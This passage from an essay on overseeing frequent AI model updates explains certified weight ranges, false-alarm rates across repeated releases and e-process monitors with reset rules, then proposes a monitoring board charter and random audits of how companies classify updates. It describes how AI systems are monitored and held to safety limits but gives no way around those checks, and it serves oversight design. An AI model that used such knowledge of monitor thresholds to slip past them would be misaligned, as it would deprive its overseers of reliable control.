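A company could also restrict the update itself. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around a model's current weights within which every model meets a chosen requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on one task. In the simplest form, each weight gets a lowest and a highest permitted value. A program calculates how far the model's outputs could change if the weights took any values in their ranges, and widens the ranges as far as the requirement allows. If later training pushes a weight out of its range, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

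The guarantee holds whatever data the engineers use for the update, even data chosen to cause harm, so they don't have to test that requirement again. This could be very useful for a filter that a company retrains often. In one experiment, the researchers converted online comments into numbers with language models from OpenAI and other companies, then trained a single final layer to recognise hate speech. They updated the layer on five other sets of comments, and could often guarantee that it kept much of its accuracy on the first set.

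A chatbot is a much harder case. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the calculated limits become looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. Their language experiments changed only the final layer and left the language models unchanged. The guarantee also covers only one requirement on one kind of data, so a model could keep its accuracy on hate speech while getting worse at other tasks. It does not cover changes to prompts or tools.

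Rare harms are a problem here too, because the company has only a sample of test cases. The researchers allow for this with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. At 95% confidence, 10,000 test cases give a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points, and reducing the margin to 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million cases. Other formulas require far fewer when harms are rare, but the company would still have to test about 30,000 cases without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

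### The cost of starting again 26 times a year

A company that releases an update every two weeks produces 26 versions a year. Suppose it monitors each version from scratch, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Even if every version is harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%.

The company could divide a single 5% allowance among the 26 versions, giving each about 0.19%, but this makes every test weaker. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a certain increase in harm at the 5% level has only a 34% chance at the 0.19% level. Restoring the 80% chance would take about 2.25 times as much data on every version, and the company has only two weeks to collect it before the next release.

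Dividing the allowance isn't always worth it. If the company didn't divide it, it would average 1.3 false alarms a year. If each leads to a few days of investigation, catching most of the harmful updates is well worth that extra work. If an alarm automatically removes a version from service, false alarms are more disruptive and the stricter level makes more sense.

### Looking at the data every day

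These figures assume that the company analyses each version's data once. In practice it will check the data every day, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested what it calls the industry default, repeatedly applying an ordinary significance test to the most recent data. On two datasets, this raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

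An e-process avoids the problem. It is a running score for the evidence against a claim, and it behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair, or worse than fair, if the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that a version harms no more than 1 session in 1,000, and the monitor bets that the rate is really 3 in 1,000. The score starts at 1. After each harmful session the monitor multiplies it by 0.003/0.001, which is 3. After each harmless session it multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the average multiplier is

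0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997/0.999) = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then shows that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. Four harms in the first 1,000 sessions would bring the score to about 11, and a fifth would bring it to about 33 and set off the alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same kind of threshold for a monitor that checks a language model's work after each step.

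A confidence sequence does the same for estimates. It is a series of intervals, recalculated as data arrive, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that both methods remain valid whenever someone stops, for whatever reason. *Optimal Labelling Designs* applies this idea to the release decision, with a test that can show at any time that an update improved a model, worsened it or left it within a set tolerance.

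When the company releases an update, it still has to decide what happens to the score. Suppose the old version ran 5,000 sessions without causing harm, which reduced the score to about 0.00004. The new version then causes harm in 1 session in 100, ten times the permitted rate. The table compares three rules.

| Rule at each update | Average sessions before the alarm | Chance of any false alarm in 26 harmless versions |
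|---|---|---|
| Keep the score, alarm at 20 | About 1,500 | At most 5% |
| Return the score to 1, alarm at 20 | About 400 | Up to 74% |
| Return the score to 1, alarm at 520 | About 750 | At most 5% |

If the company keeps the score after an update, the old version's good record delays the alarm, and about 11 more people are harmed than under the quickest rule. Returning the score to 1 and raising the threshold is a reasonable compromise, but the threshold depends on the number of updates. A company that released twice as many updates would need to double the threshold to 1,040.

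*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proposes a monitor for a service that answers questions from private document collections. The monitor never resets its score and tests the broader claim that every configuration stayed within its own error limit. Each new configuration still needs its own calibration, since a threshold that suits one model may not suit the next. An alarm shows only that some configuration exceeded its limit, so engineers would have to find out which one.

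An update to an automated judge can look like a change in the product, so *Who Drifted* runs a separate e-process on the judge, using a fixed share of cases set aside for it. In its experiments, this method kept false alarms within the limit and detected every change in the judge when there were enough set-aside cases to reveal it. A well-calibrated older method also kept false alarms low but missed a subtle change.

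### What a monitoring board's charter would need

Someone has to choose these thresholds, and a company with a release waiting has an interest in lenient ones. *RADE* argues that the operator should not set the limits on harm alone, and suggests regulators, independent reviewers or the people at risk as alternatives. In a drug trial, much of this work belongs to the data monitoring board. The charter of a similar board for an AI system would need at least five provisions:

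1. The company keeps a log of every change to the weights, prompts, filters, tools, routing and default settings. Each entry gives the date and the users who got the change, and the board can read all of it.
2. The board approves a written list of the claims that each kind of change reopens. It can overrule the company's classification of any update.
3. The company keeps the last fully assessed version and the best earlier ones in working order, so that it can compare each new version with them. It also leaves a random share of users on the previous version for a few weeks, unless that version is unsafe.
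4. The company can't release another major update until it has enough data to settle the claims that the last one reopened. Urgent repairs are exempt, but the board reviews them soon afterwards.
5. The board can halt a rollout or order a return to an earlier version when a result crosses a limit set in advance. The release resumes only after the company presents a revised safety case.

Review capacity limits how often a company can release versions that reopen a claim. If a claim needs 30,000 clean sessions and reviewers can check 2,000 a day, any version that reopens it has to stay in service for at least 15 days. A company that wants to release faster can pay for more reviewers.

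The power to pause should be stronger than in a drug trial, where the board usually only recommends stopping. A drug company that ignores its board must still show its results to a regulator before selling the drug. An AI company already has its product on sale, so it could ignore a recommendation indefinitely.

### Existing proposals

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) comes closest to proposing such a board. Participating AI companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay evaluators, so that no company pays the people who examine it. An evaluator's concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit for each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive would have the power to stop very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents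 outside a sandbox. That power would probably not cover smaller steps, such as a new prompt or filter in an existing product.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would give a board more power, but within a single central project to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most tasks). An act of Congress would authorise a civilian-led board of technical experts to permit or forbid the project's actions. Any staff member worried about an imminent, extreme risk could start a short pause, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. Training could resume only after the technical team had presented a safety case. A company could adopt a milder form of the staff rule for ordinary releases. Such a rule would have given ChatGPT's tone team a way to delay the April 2025 update.

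Existing bodies are weaker. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act can raise concerns about general-purpose models but has no independent power to demand access or require action. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. They would be well placed to read a change log and judge an update, but a right to publish would not let them stop a release.

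Company boards rarely do this work either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that a board-level committee oversaw risk at only three of 12 companies. OpenAI's board can reverse a management decision, but at most of the companies the chief executive has wide discretion over releases. A company can also close a board it created. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) reports that Axon, which sells police equipment, effectively ended its AI ethics board in 2022 after three years.

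### Who should classify an update

The case for letting the company classify its own updates is mostly practical. Its engineers know what they changed and which parts of the product depend on it. At the pace of Claude Code in spring 2026, a board would have to classify about 300 releases a year, and security repairs would have to wait for its review. The case against is that the company pays for every claim it reopens, so it has a reason to reopen few. Even an honest engineer could have thought Anthropic's limit on response length was too small to matter.

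It would be sensible for the company to classify each update first, using the board's written list, and for the board to check a random sample. If a company labels 300 updates a year as minor and 10 of them are not, a board that examines 30 at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the 10. To discourage wrong labels, the board could then require the company to reopen all the claims that a mislabeled update might have affected.

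The disagreement measure can also help, even though it bounds rare harms only weakly. Before each release, the company could run the old and new versions on a fixed set of requests, and the board could decide in advance how much disagreement is too much for a minor update. Running the old version twice would show how much disagreement to expect by chance. This check would catch many prompt changes that look harmless but alter the system's responses. A fault like Claude Code's caching bug could still get through, so the board would also need complaint rates from a group of users held back from the update.
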